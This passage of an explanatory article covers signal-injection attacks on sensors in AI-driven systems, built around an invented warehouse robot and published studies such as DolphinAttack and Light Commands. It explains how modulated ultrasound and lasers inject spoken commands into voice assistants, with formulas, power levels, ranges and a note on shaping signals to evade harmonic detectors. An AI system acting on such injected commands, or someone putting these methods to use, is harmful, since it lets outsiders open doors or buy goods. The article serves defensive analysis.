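# Sensor trust in embedded AI: how unintended physical signals pass for real inputs, and how to check readings before acting on them

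## How a physical signal becomes a number the system believes

A sensor responds to something physical, such as sound, light, heat or movement, and outputs a number. Robots, cars, voice assistants and medical devices act on those numbers, often without a person looking at them first. Engineers have long studied how accurate the numbers are. Researchers in the younger field of sensor security study whether a number came from what the sensor is meant to measure. A microphone can output a clean recording of a voice when nobody has spoken, if laser light or ultrasound produces the same voltage a voice would.

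In their "systematization of knowledge" paper *SoK*, which organizes existing security research, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) link incorrect sensor measurements to factory explosions, airplane crashes and deaths caused by industrial robots. They also note that sensors fall into more than 350 categories. Most share the same few parts, so one example can explain much about the others.

### From a spoken word to a movement

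A hypothetical warehouse robot carries crates between the shelves and a packing bench. It has a microphone for spoken orders, cameras, a distance sensor and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. When a worker at the bench says "forward", the robot drives forward.

The word starts as a pressure wave in the air. It has a source and a direction, and a moving mouth to go with it. At the microphone the wave pushes a thin membrane, the membrane's movement changes an electrical capacitance, and this change produces a varying voltage. The part that does this work, turning a physical quantity into an electrical signal, is the transducer. In most small microphones it is a MEMS device (micro-electromechanical systems, meaning tiny moving structures on a chip). Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, describe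 the ideal transducer with the formula v(t) = α · s(t). The voltage v at time t equals the physical signal s multiplied by a constant α, the sensor's sensitivity. The formula has no term for the source. The voltage follows the movement of the membrane, whatever moved it, so the direction of the sound and even the kind of energy involved are gone after the first step. (Several microphones together could recover the direction by comparing arrival times. One microphone cannot.)

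This voltage is weak, so it passes through signal conditioning, the amplifiers and filters between the transducer and the digital output. The amplifier enlarges any voltage on its input wire, including voltage that comes from radio waves instead of the membrane, because the wire can act as an antenna. It outputs one combined signal, with no record of how much came from each source.

Amplifiers also distort. At its maximum output an amplifier stops following its input, a state known as saturation, and the peaks of the signal come out flat. Below that limit the output is still not exactly proportional to the input. Engineers call this nonlinearity and often write it as a series:

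output = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …

The squared term matters most for security. If the input x contains two frequencies, f₁ and f₂, squaring it creates new ones, including the difference f₁ − f₂. Two tones too high to hear can therefore produce an audible tone, and nothing in the output shows that the circuit created it.

Next, a filter weakens frequencies outside the range of interest but does not remove them all. Yan, Shin and colleagues point out in *SoK*, an earlier systematization from 2020, that real filters have a transition range around the cut-off frequency, where signals lose only part of their strength. They also describe a drawback of better filters. If saturation or nonlinearity has already created a false audible signal before the filter, a good filter passes that signal and removes the high-frequency one that caused it, leaving the robot with a clean recording but without the best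 evidence that it is false.

The analog-to-digital converter (ADC) samples the voltage at fixed intervals and outputs numbers. If the robot's ADC takes 16,000 samples a second, it can represent frequencies up to half that rate, 8,000 Hz. If a 15,000 Hz tone gets past the filter, its samples match those of a 1,000 Hz tone. This effect, called aliasing, makes a fast signal look slow because the ADC sampled it too rarely, and no later software can undo it from the samples alone. The ADC's input stage weakens high frequencies somewhat, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, report that its cut-off is often much higher than the sampling rate, so designers need a separate filter in front. They also describe tests on six ADCs, of three types and from four manufacturers. All six could recover a slow signal that the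 experimenters had imposed on the strength of a much faster wave.

The samples now travel to the robot's processor over a short, standard digital link such as I2C or SPI. Software stores them in a block of memory that a programmer has labeled "audio". A plain stream of samples doesn't include a record of what produced each value. The programmer chose the label by assuming that the values came from sound, which the microphone did not verify.

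A speech model is a neural network that takes a stretch of audio samples and outputs the most likely words. In a simple design it passes on only the text, dropping the loudness, tone of voice and background sounds that a later check might have used. The word then goes to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that maps camera images and instructions to robot movements, and the wheels turn. The VLA model would receive the same seven-letter string if the worker had been away and some other signal had produced it.

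Yan and colleagues call this arrangement a "chain of blind trust": each component works as if its input were valid. They also put it in mathematical form. Each component is a function of the signal that arrives and of the noise that arrives with it. For three components the sensor's output is

y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x, n₁), n₂), n₃)

where x is the physical signal at the transducer and n₁ to n₃ are the noise at each stage. They shorten this to y = f(x, n). An attacker adds a further set of signals, a, and the output becomes y = f(x, n + a). The system receives y and has to infer x. But a spoken word with no interference can give the same y as silence plus the right interference, so a perfect imitation would leave nothing in y to find. Attackers rarely achieve a perfect imitation, and many detection methods depend on the traces that an imperfect one leaves.

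Even crude interference can get through if nobody has built a check. A thermocouple is a temperature sensor that produces a small voltage from heat. In one demonstration, malicious electromagnetic waves made the software behind a thermocouple display −1409 °F (about −801 °C), which is far below absolute zero, the lowest temperature that physics allows (about −273 °C). This probably happened because a conversion formula will turn almost any voltage into degrees, and nobody had added a rule to reject impossible results. Such a rule is easy to write and worth having, but it would not help the robot with the word "forward", because a worker could easily say that.

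### Which signals can change a reading

Designers build a sensor so that its digital output depends on a physical signal in an intended way. Xiao and colleagues write this relation as y = f(x) and define the other cases by how they differ from it.

- An in-band signal is of the kind and range that the designers meant the sensor to measure. For the robot's microphone, this is audible sound, from 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz.
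- An out-of-band signal is any other signal that still changes the sensor's output. It is either out-of-range or cross-field.
- An out-of-range signal is of the right physical kind but beyond the designed strength or frequency. Ultrasound at a microphone is one case, and so is light too intense for a camera. The sensor still responds, but by a different rule, f′(x).
- A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind, such as light at a microphone or sound at a motion sensor. It adds a response of its own, g(z), to the intended output, or distorts that output.

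Accuracy tests usually do not reveal these responses. Xiao and colleagues observe that manufacturers mostly test sensors with in-band signals and that datasheets typically omit cross-field responses.

Xiao and colleagues propose a seven-by-seven table for finding the possible routes. Its rows and columns list the same kinds of signal: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. Each cell represents a conversion of energy from one kind to another. A voice reaches the robot's circuits through an acoustic-to-mechanical conversion at the membrane, then a mechanical-to-electrical one. Laser light on a microphone can take a longer route, from optical to thermal, thermal to mechanical, and mechanical to electrical. Both routes end in the same cell, so the circuit behind the membrane cannot tell them apart. In general, a sensor is vulnerable if some chain of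 conversions turns a signal that an outsider can send into an electrical signal, and then into a measurable digital output.

A designer can use the table as a prompt, starting from the electrical column and working backward. It does not rank the danger, which also depends on whether the conversion is efficient enough for an attacker to use. Heat, for instance, affects many amplifiers, yet Xiao and colleagues found no attack that had directly exploited a thermal cross-field signal, because heat is hard to send over a distance and slow to change.

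Readers of the older literature will find the word "band" used in different senses. Yan and colleagues use it only for frequency. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen take it from communications, where "out-of-band" refers to a channel other than the intended one. For example, the drip counter on a medical infusion pump has an infrared lamp facing a receiver, and each falling drop briefly dims the light. Researchers blinded the receiver with an infrared laser. Yan and colleagues list this as an in-band attack because the receiver detects infrared. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen count it as out-of-band because the pump doesn't need to take in light from outside. Xiao and colleagues classify it as an out-of-range attack because the laser is stronger than the receiver was designed to handle.

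An in-band signal can also be false. A lidar measures distance by emitting laser pulses and timing their return, and an attacker can send it pulses of the kind it is built to detect. Blocking every out-of-band signal would not stop this attack. Xiao and colleagues exclude such lidar spoofing from their analysis, as do Giechaskiel and Rasmussen.

### What encryption and signed data protect

Cryptography is the usual defense against false data, and for some attacks it is the right one. For example, car tires report their pressure by radio, and an attacker can send false pressure messages that set off a warning light. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude such cases from their survey because cryptography can easily protect a digital interface. Encryption hides a message from outsiders, and a digital signature lets the receiver check that the message came from the holder of a secret key and that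 nobody changed it on the way.

The robot's microphone can sign a sample only after the analog-to-digital converter has produced it, and by then any false signal is already part of the sample. When the processor checks the signature, the check correctly succeeds, because the number did come from that microphone and nobody altered it afterward. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that the earlier step, converting a physical quantity into an electrical one, "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". To be authenticated, a sound wave would have to carry something that only the worker could produce and that the microphone could verify, and ordinary speech carries no secret key.

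A sensor can still be attacked through its transducer when the manufacturer puts the transducer, the ADC and a microcontroller on one chip with only digital outputs. This design removes the analog wires between chips, but the transducer is still exposed to the outside world. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite successful acoustic attacks on gyroscopes and accelerometers of this kind.

Active sensors can partly avoid the problem. A lidar or radar emits a signal and measures what comes back, so the system can vary the emission unpredictably and test whether the change appears in the reading. This challenge-response check gives some evidence that the returning signal depends on the one the robot sent, which a signature cannot provide. The check doesn't work for the robot's microphone, which is a passive sensor and only receives signals.

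### Four causes of a wrong reading

Signal injection means deliberately changing a sensor's output with a physical signal. It is one of four common causes of a wrong reading, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

Noise is an unwanted disturbance from the circuit or its surroundings. In the warehouse, the wiring of a nearby motor might add a hum to the microphone's signal. No one chooses the noise, and much of it varies from moment to moment, so filtering and averaging reduce it. A broken part, such as a torn membrane or a loose connector, tends to produce an error that stays with the component, so a second microphone will usually give a different reading.

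When the scene itself is altered, the sensor still works properly. For example, somebody sticks a printed patch on a warehouse sign, and a robot's vision model mistakes the sign for a different one. The camera has recorded the patch accurately, but the model misinterprets the image. Yan and colleagues give the example of a hairdryer heating a thermocouple, which correctly measures the air around it but gives a misleading reading for the room. A better camera or thermocouple would not help. They suggest measures elsewhere in the system, such as combining several sensors, or liveness detection, which tests whether the finger on a fingerprint reader belongs to a living person.

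Signal injection changes a sensor's reading without changing the physical quantity the sensor is meant to measure. For example, ultrasound can make a microphone record a word that nobody spoke. An attacker may simply jam the sensor so that it gives no usable reading or, more ambitiously, spoof it so that it reports a false value that looks legitimate. Because the attacker chooses the signal, remedies for noise and broken parts become less reliable. Averaging readings over time may not remove an injected signal, and a second microphone of the same model, mounted beside the first, may receive the same ultrasound and produce the same false reading.

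Injection differs from noise in intent, since both enter Yan and colleagues' formula at the same places. Xiao and colleagues learned from system developers that vibration sensors at certain positions on a motherboard gave inaccurate measurements because of the system's own resonance, with no attacker present. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen trace several attacks to earlier studies of accidental interference, including research on mobile phones and pacemakers. Fault reports about interference are therefore worth rereading, because they may describe a route that an attacker could use.

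### How the field developed

In 2009 Rasmussen and colleagues, while designing a security protocol for medical implants, noticed that a radio signal could induce a current in an ultrasound receiver as if sound had arrived. *Ghost Talk*, a 2013 paper by Foo Kune and colleagues, made such effects its main topic and used radio waves to inject false signals into heart devices and microphones. Over the next few years other groups used sound to attack motion sensors and ultrasound to attack voice assistants. In 2018 Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu proposed a common name, "transduction attack", for attacks that exploit the physics of a sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen preferred "out-of-band signal injection" in their survey, partly because an attack may enter through the wiring rather than the sensor. They noted that all openly known attacks had so far taken place in laboratories. Yan and colleagues, including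 Fu and Xu, kept the 2018 name and added the chain of functions described above. Yu and colleagues credit an earlier model by Giechaskiel and others with a method for calculating the security level of real devices such as smartphones, and Yan's group with extending the analysis along the whole signal path. In February 2026 Xiao and colleagues presented their classification by energy conversion at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They also graded published attacks by range, cost, equipment size and the knowledge an attacker needs, because they were concerned that researchers tend to choose conditions that favor the attack.

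## Listing what each reading is assumed to prove

An analyst judging whether a robot can safely act on its sensors first lists what the robot does with each reading and what conditions must hold for that action to be right. Each of these conditions is a trust assumption. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) uses the term for "explicit or implicit choices to trust a domain to behave as expected", where a domain is any part of the real world that matters to the system. Many of these choices are implicit. For example, most analysts leave the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, off the list. Ken Thompson showed in his 1983 Turing Award lecture that a compiler could add hidden entry points to the programs it produces.

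Every security argument depends on some trust assumption, if only that whatever the analyst left out will do no harm. Proving such an assumption would require ruling out both malice and accident, which is rarely possible. Haley and colleagues therefore ask for a written argument for each assumption, with properties of the system as evidence.

### From a reading to a fact

Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) uses a lift to explain how software can act on things it has no direct access to. The software cannot read the car's position, only a bit in memory that is on when a sensor in the shaft is on. It needs facts that connect the two, and Jackson lists some of them. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. If the software switches the motor off as soon as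 the sensor comes on, the car stops 0.25 inch below the floor.

Jackson writes the general pattern as

E, S ⊢ R

where E is the set of facts about the environment, S is the specification of what the machine must do, and R is the result that the customer wants. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S without any further knowledge. If E is false, the software can meet S exactly and R can still fail.

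Jackson's partial list for the lift omits a fact that matters for security. It includes the fact that the sensor is on *if* the car is near the floor, but the software also depends on the sensor being on *only if* the car is near the floor. If a stray signal switched the sensor on while the car was between floors, the car would stop there, even though every fact on the list would still be true.

People make the same mistake when they treat a sensor's accuracy as evidence of where its signal came from. In an accuracy test, an engineer applies a known quantity and checks the reading. This shows that if the quantity is present, the sensor gives that reading, but acting on a reading requires knowing that if the sensor gives it, the quantity is present. Tests for electromagnetic interference come closer to showing this, though Xiao and colleagues note that they cover only certain frequency ranges.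 Finer resolution doesn't help either. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) reports that the six ADCs mentioned earlier all let injected signals through, with resolutions ranging from 8 to 24 bits (256 to about 16.8 million voltage levels).

### An inventory for the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot now needs more detail. Its numbers are invented, like the robot itself. It drives at up to 1.5 m/s and can open the gate to the loading yard by sending a command over the warehouse network. It has five kinds of sensor:

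- an array of four microphones for spoken orders
- a camera with a stabilizer, which moves the lens to cancel shaking
- an IMU
- a laser distance sensor, which is a simple lidar
- magnetic encoders, which count the rotation of the wheels.

The inventory has one row for each.

| Sensor | Quantity intended | Possible range and rate of change | Who can get a signal to it | Most harmful action that depends on it |
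|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone array | Speech near the robot | About 100 to 8,000 Hz; the speaker's direction changes at walking pace | Anyone within earshot or line of sight | Opening the gate for a stranger |
| Stabilized camera | Appearance of the scene ahead | Black to full brightness; fixed objects shift in the image only as the robot moves | Anyone in view, or close enough to disturb the stabilizer with sound | Driving toward a person |
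| IMU | Acceleration and rotation of the robot | Up to 2 m/s² and 90° per second; at least 0.5 s to reach full turning speed | Anyone close enough to send strong sound; the robot's own motors | Swerving into a person |
| Laser distance sensor | Distance to the nearest object ahead | 0.1 to 20 m; closing speed up to 3 m/s, with jumps when something enters or leaves the beam | Anyone in line of sight | Failing to brake |
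| Wheel encoders | Speed of each wheel | 0 to 1.5 m/s; changes by at most 2 m/s each second | Anyone who can bring a magnet or a transmitter close | Driving too fast |

The quantity a sensor is meant to measure often differs from the signal it receives. Yan and colleagues call the quantity the measurand and the signal the stimulus. For example, an accelerometer's measurand is acceleration, but its stimulus is force. The robot's distance sensor receives light, and the software infers a distance from it. Writing both down helps the analyst see what the software has to assume.

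The limits on range and rate should come from physics and the robot's design. If the analyst bases them only on past readings, the software may reject a true reading because it is new. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, found that its software had excluded a temperature sensor in Alaska after flagging real readings as errors. Limits that are too loose can let false readings through. The laser reading can jump when a person steps into the beam, so a simple limit on its rate of change would either reject that real jump or allow many false ones.

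The column on who can reach the sensor should include attackers who can't touch it. Most of the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed assume an attacker who never touches the target but may have studied an identical device. Researchers have reached microphones from 25 m away with a laser, and motion sensors from 7.7 m away with sound. The source may also be inside the robot, since malicious software could play sound through its speaker.

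People most often leave out the last column. Without it, an analyst might treat the microphones as a convenience and the distance sensor as the safety device, although in this design the microphones control who gets into the building. To fill in the column, the analyst can start from the robot's actions and work back to the readings each one needs. The analyst doesn't need to know who would attack or why. Haley and colleagues point out that an attacker's gain need not match the owner's loss, and give the example of Robert Morris, whose Internet Worm did millions of dollars of damage, apparently as an experiment.

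### Six trust assumptions

When the software acts on a row of the table, it relies mostly on six assumptions, each given a short name for easy reference.

- Selectivity: only the intended quantity moves the output. This fails if loud sound shakes the tiny moving parts of the IMU and the output shows a rotation that never happened.
- Range: the signal is within the strength and frequency that the sensor was designed for. This fails if a strong light saturates the camera. The image turns white, and the software cannot tell a lamp from a white wall.
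- Proportionality: the output rises and falls in proportion to the input. This fails if the microphone's amplifier turns two ultrasonic tones into an audible one.
- Source: the signal comes from the thing that the software takes it to come from. This fails if the distance sensor counts a pulse from somebody else's laser as its own echo. The pulse can be of the right kind and strength, so the first three assumptions may all hold.
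- Timeliness: the reading describes the present. This fails if a software fault makes the distance sensor's last value repeat. At 1.5 m/s, a distance that is half a second old is wrong by up to 75 cm, even if nothing else in the warehouse has moved.
- Independence: whatever makes one sensor's reading wrong leaves the others right. This fails if two sensors share a power cable and interference travels along it to both. Xiao and colleagues give this as a reason why extra sensors do not protect against interference that arrives through the wiring.

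Independence is easy to overlook because it concerns pairs of sensors and so has no row of its own in the inventory. It can also fail without an attacker. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket took off with two inertial reference systems, units that supply the rocket's guidance and attitude data. Both failed, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), which presents the inquiry's findings, attributes the loss to specification and design errors in the units' software. A second unit with the same software protects against a broken part, but not against an error they share. Selectivity also failed, because the main computer interpreted a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data.

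An analyst can record how independent each pair of sensors is by listing what the two share: power supply, wiring, model, software, and the people who can reach both. On the invented robot, the IMU and the camera's stabilizer both contain motion sensors, so one loud sound might affect both.

### What "open the gate" depends on

Suppose the microphone output contains the words "open the gate", and the robot opens it. The action is right only if an authorized person asked for it. Getting from the words to that conclusion takes seven premises:

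1. Movement of the membrane produced the voltage.
2. Sound moved the membrane.
3. The sound in the air contained those words.
4. A person near the robot spoke them.
5. The person spoke them just now.
6. The person had permission to open the gate.
7. The person meant the words as an order to the robot.

In Jackson's notation, these premises belong to E. The specification S is to send the command to the gate when the words appear in the audio. The requirement R is that the gate opens only when an authorized person has asked. The next table lists different events that can produce the same words, and the first premise each one makes false.

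| What happened | First false premise |
|---|---|
| Radio waves induced a voltage in the microphone's wiring | Movement of the membrane produced the voltage |
| Laser light made the membrane move | Sound moved the membrane |
| Ultrasound arrived, and the microphone's circuit turned it into speech | The sound in the air contained those words |
| A loudspeaker played a recording | A person near the robot spoke them |
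| A software fault processed an old order again | The person spoke them just now |
| A visitor gave the order | The person had permission to open the gate |
| A worker told a colleague, "Don't open the gate yet" | The person meant the words as an order to the robot |

Radio waves and laser light violate the selectivity assumption. Ultrasound violates range and proportionality, the loudspeaker violates the source assumption, and the repeated order violates timeliness. The visitor and worker cases violate none of the six assumptions because the microphones recorded real speech correctly, so even a perfect microphone would not prevent those two mistakes.

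The table also shows how little a single check can prove. The four microphones can estimate the direction of a sound, which is useful against some interference in the wiring. But sound from a loudspeaker also comes from a direction, so the estimate doesn't show that a person spoke.

Permission is harder to check, because the words of an order don't prove that the speaker is allowed to give it. Jackson describes a similar problem with the lift, where a customer wants a request canceled if the passenger who made it gets out early. No software can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because a button press does not identify the passenger. Jackson concludes that the equipment would have to change. The warehouse might likewise need a badge reader at the gate. Recognizing the worker's voice would give some evidence of permission, but a good recording would have the same voice.

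### How much control the robot could tolerate

Giechaskiel and colleagues define three levels of security to distinguish false signals that only disturb a reading from those that let an attacker choose it. In their model, the attacker may send any signal v(t) whose peak voltage stays within a limit V. The limit also stands in for distance, because an attacker using radio waves needs four times the power from twice as far away.

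Even without an attack, a reading differs a little from the sensor's true voltage s(t), because the ADC rounds it, with an error of at most Q, and because there is noise. Let N⁻¹(p) be the smallest amount that the noise stays within with probability p. Let E_s be the size of the difference between the ADC's output and s(t) at each sample. If the attacker wants to add a waveform w(t), let E_s+w be the difference between the output and s(t) + w(t). The number ε, where 0 ≤ ε < 1, sets how strict the test is. The probabilities are over the samples recorded during the attack.

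- Universal security: for every permitted v(t), Pr[E_s ≥ Q + N⁻¹((1 + ε)/2)] ≤ (1 + ε)/2. In words, no permitted signal disturbs the readings by more than the allowed amount too often.
- Selective security against w(t): for every permitted v(t), Pr[E_s+w ≥ Q + N⁻¹((2 − ε)/2)] > (2 − ε)/2. In words, the output usually stays clearly different from what the attacker wanted.
- Existential security: there is at least one representable waveform w(t) against which the system is selectively secure. A waveform is representable if it stays within the ADC's voltage limits and contains no frequency above half the sampling rate.

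Existential and universal attacks have the opposite names from the security they defeat. An *existential* injection, which only disturbs the readings, defeats *universal* security, and a *universal* injection, in which the attacker can produce any waveform, defeats *existential* security. A *selective* injection produces one chosen waveform. The terms come from research on forging digital signatures.

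Giechaskiel and colleagues tested the definitions on a smartphone's microphone input. For simple disturbance, they measured a critical ε of 0.892, the value below which the phone is not universally secure. At that value, about 95% of the samples were wrong by more than Q plus an amount that noise alone exceeds only about 5% of the time. A pure tone was harder to inject cleanly, with a critical value of 0.562 for selective injection, but spoken commands worked at 23 of the 26 carrier frequencies in the first round of tests because speech recognition works on noisy and distorted speech. They fed the signals in by wire, so the tests don't show how far away an attacker could stand.

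Selective security against one perfect recording of "open the gate" would therefore not be enough for the gate. The robot needs it against every waveform that its speech model would transcribe as those words. Testing can disprove this security but can't fully prove it, because the definition covers every signal within the limit and a tester can try only some of them.

Existential security is too weak for any of the robot's sensors, because it guarantees only that there is at least one waveform the attacker cannot produce, and that waveform may be harmless. Universal security would be enough, but it is often more than the robot needs. If the distance sensor gives an obviously wrong reading or the camera image is blurred, the robot can stop, and the warehouse loses some time. The robot does need protection against a believable reading of a clear path when somebody is standing there, and against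 a camera image that hides a person.

The IMU and the wheel encoders need protection against small, steady errors as well as large ones. A false rotation of 1° per second is well within the range in the inventory. If the robot added it up for a minute without correction, its heading estimate would be wrong by 60°. The robot could tolerate an encoder reading that is too high better than one that is too low, because a high reading would make it slow down.

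For the microphones, the answer depends on the action. A false "stop" causes only a short delay, so the robot can tolerate an attacker who injects that word. But if a spoken "stop" is the only way to halt the robot, an attacker can keep it moving by drowning out the word with noise. The microphones would then need universal security, which is hard to achieve in a noisy warehouse. A physical stop button on a separate circuit removes that need.

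## Checking microphones for ultrasound and light

Ultrasound and laser light, two of the signals that could make the warehouse robot open its gate, act on the microphone itself. They leave different traces and enter by different routes, so a microphone that resists one may still respond to the other.

### Inside a MEMS microphone

A MEMS microphone is a package a few millimeters wide with a small hole, the sound port. Sound enters through the port and bends a thin membrane called the diaphragm. A fixed plate with holes, the back plate, sits parallel to the diaphragm. The two form a capacitor, a pair of conductors that holds electric charge. Its voltage is V = Q/C, where Q is the charge and C is the capacitance. Q stays nearly constant, so the voltage changes when the diaphragm moves and alters C (Zhang et al., *DolphinAttack*, 2017).

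A chip in the same package amplifies this tiny change, and in digital microphones it also converts it to bits. Many microphone makers cover the chip with a drop of opaque resin, called glob top, to protect it. The product's maker lines up the microphone's port with a hole in the casing and usually adds a fine mesh to keep out dirt. The mesh has to let air through for the microphone to work, and it often lets light through too.

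### How ultrasound turns into speech

Suppose an attacker wants the robot to record a tone of audible frequency ω without anyone nearby hearing it. The attacker can play an ultrasonic tone of frequency Ω and make its strength rise and fall at the frequency ω:

x = (1 + m cos ωt) cos Ωt

Here t is time, and m, between 0 and 1, sets how far the strength varies. Multiplying out gives three tones:

x = cos Ωt + (m/2) cos (Ω + ω)t + (m/2) cos (Ω − ω)t

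If the audible tone is 1,000 Hz and the ultrasonic one is 30,000 Hz, the air carries tones at 29,000, 30,000 and 31,000 Hz. People can't hear any of them, and a filter placed after an ideal microphone would remove all three.

A real microphone is slightly nonlinear. Its output is approximately

y = a₁x + a₂x²

where a₁ is the intended amplification and a₂ is much smaller. The first term contains only the three ultrasonic tones. The second contains the square of the input:

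x² = (1 + m cos ωt)² cos² Ωt

Since cos² Ωt = ½ + ½ cos 2Ωt, one half of the square stays at low frequencies. The other half moves up to around 2Ω (60,000 Hz in the example), where the filter removes it. Multiplied by a₂, the low-frequency half is

(a₂/2)(1 + 2m cos ωt + m² cos² ωt) = a₂(½ + m²/4) + a₂m cos ωt + (a₂m²/4) cos 2ωt

The constant term carries no sound, and audio circuits usually block it. The term a₂m cos ωt is the audible tone the attacker wanted. The last term is the second harmonic, an extra tone at twice that frequency with amplitude a₂m²/4.

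A defender can look for this harmonic. Its size is m/4 times that of the wanted tone, so at m = 1 it is a quarter as strong. The factor a₂ cancels out, so a more linear amplifier weakens both tones but leaves their ratio unchanged. Most real sound comes through a₁ instead. A real tone A cos ωt produces an output of size a₁A and a harmonic of size a₂A²/2, so the ratio is a₂A/(2a₁), which is small in a good microphone at normal volume.

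An attacker can weaken the harmonic by lowering m, but this also weakens the wanted tone. At m = 0.4, the harmonic is a tenth as strong as the tone, and the tone is 40% as strong as it was at m = 1.

Speech is harder to judge than a single tone because voices naturally contain harmonics, so energy at twice some frequency is not suspicious in itself. If s is the speech waveform, the attacker sends (1 + s) cos Ωt, and the low-frequency output is a₂(½ + s + s²/2). A detector therefore has to test whether part of the recording follows s², the square of the speech. Finding no such component doesn't prove that the sound was real, because an attacker who knows the formula could shape the ultrasound in advance to cancel much of the s² term.

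### From a test tone to working commands

Before DolphinAttack, engineers knew that amplifiers could recover an audible signal in this way, but not whether microphones could. Zhang and colleagues modeled the microphone with the same square law, at m = 1. Their list of the resulting frequencies omits the second harmonic, although their formula produces it. They then played a 2,000 Hz tone on a 20,000 Hz carrier to a MEMS microphone and to an electret microphone, an older type that uses a permanently charged material. Both outputs contained the 2,000 Hz tone. They measured at the microphone's own output, before the separate amplifier on the test board, so the tone had arisen inside the microphone package, before any filter a product designer might add.

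The group then tested spoken commands on 16 device models with seven speech recognition systems. They made an iPhone start a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated an Audi's navigation system. Each kind of attack worked on at least one of the seven speech systems. Some of the systems accepted their wake word, the phrase that starts them listening, from any voice. Siri accepted it only from a voice it had been trained on, but the group activated Siri too.

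### Why ultrasound does not reach far

DolphinAttack worked inaudibly at up to about 175 cm, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). In parallel work, Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported attacks that succeeded every time on an Android phone at 3 m and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at 2 m.

The recovered voice weakens quickly with distance because of the squaring. If the ultrasound arrives with half the amplitude, the recovered voice is a quarter as strong. Sound from a small source loses half its amplitude each time the distance doubles, and air absorbs some of the ultrasound as well. The attacker can turn up the loudspeaker to compensate, but loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so part of the ultrasound turns into a voice at audible frequencies at the loudspeaker itself. Doubling the amplitude makes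 this leak four times as strong, and above a certain power, people near the loudspeaker can hear the command.

In 2018 Roy and colleagues reduced the audible leakage by dividing the signal among 61 loudspeakers. Each played a narrow band of frequencies, and squaring a narrow band produces mostly very low audible tones, which people hear poorly. This extended the range to about 7.6 m in open space, with what Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe as a 6-watt source. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020), the main study of laser attacks on microphones, reports that audible leakage still limited the range. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen list nonlinearity in the air and in loudspeakers as an open problem for extending the range further.

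More recent work has made the equipment easier to hide. The portable device in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) suppresses the leak with metamaterials, structures whose shape controls how sound passes through them. It worked from more than 4 m in four scenarios, outdoors or in small private spaces. The experimenters counted a distance as within range if at least half of the attempts succeeded, so the figure is not directly comparable with Song and Mittal's 3 m.

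Ultrasound can also reach a microphone through a solid object. *SUAD* (2025) builds on an earlier attack of this kind and uses solid materials to carry commands past physical barriers. A command could therefore reach the warehouse robot through the packing bench or the charging dock, if the robot's body touches them. Otherwise, based on the published ranges, an attacker using ultrasound has to bring a loudspeaker within several meters of the robot, which in practice means into the warehouse.

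### What Light Commands tested

Light can reach a microphone from much farther away than ultrasound can. Sugawara and colleagues first aimed a 5-milliwatt (mW) laser at the sound port of a single MEMS microphone on a small circuit board and varied the beam's brightness 1,000 times a second. The microphone produced a 1,000 Hz wave with no noticeable distortion. When they increased the variation in brightness, the output grew in proportion. Blue and red lasers both worked across the audible range, from 20 to 20,000 Hz.

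Ultrasound becomes audible through the squared term in the microphone's response, which also produces a harmonic. The microphone's response to light is nearly linear and doesn't depend on that term, so a detector that checks only for the harmonic would probably miss a laser.

The researchers then tried four voice commands on 17 products, including smart speakers, phones, a tablet, a camera and a thermostat. The commands were to tell the time, set the volume to zero, buy a laser pointer and open the garage door. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognized all four commands three times in a row. In the first round, they aimed the beam with motorized mirrors from 30 cm away and measured the lowest power that worked.

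| Devices | Lowest power that worked at 30 cm | Range in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Four smart speakers and a thermostat | 0.5 to 2.9 mW | 40 to 110 m at 5 mW |
| Three phones and a tablet | 21 to 60 mW | 5 to 20 m at 60 mW |
| The eight other devices | 7 to 29 mW | 20 m to more than 50 m at 60 mW |

Consumer laser pointers in the United States can legally emit up to 5 mW, which is enough power for the first group. Two of the speakers still responded at 110 m, the full length of the corridor, so their maximum range may be longer. These results are for good conditions, with a fixed target, careful aim and little noise.

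When one speaker ran two voice assistants, one needed six times as much laser power as the other, with the same microphone and beam. Resistance to light therefore depends partly on the speech software, and an update to the robot's speech model could change it even if the hardware stays the same. It also depends on the command. At 25 m, near the limit of its range, a speaker recognized "open the garage door" in ten out of ten attempts, but never the command to buy a laser pointer. At 27 m it recognized nothing. A test for the robot should therefore use the exact words that open the gate.

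In a more realistic trial, the group placed a laser in a bell tower and aimed it at a smart speaker on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 m away. The 5 mW beam passed through a closed double-pane window and injected the command, although wind made it wobble.

The attacker needs a line of sight to the microphone's port. Opaque objects block the beam, and Sugawara and colleagues think thick fabric might too, though the thin cloth on one speaker did not. A moving target is hard to hit, so the robot is better protected while driving than while standing at the bench. More power makes precise aim less important. A modified 1-watt flashlight lit an entire speaker from 10 m and injected commands. An infrared laser, invisible to people, also worked, although the group tried it only at about 30 cm for safety.

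On their project page, Sugawara and colleagues wrote that they had seen no sign of malicious use.

### The locks and cars behind the microphone

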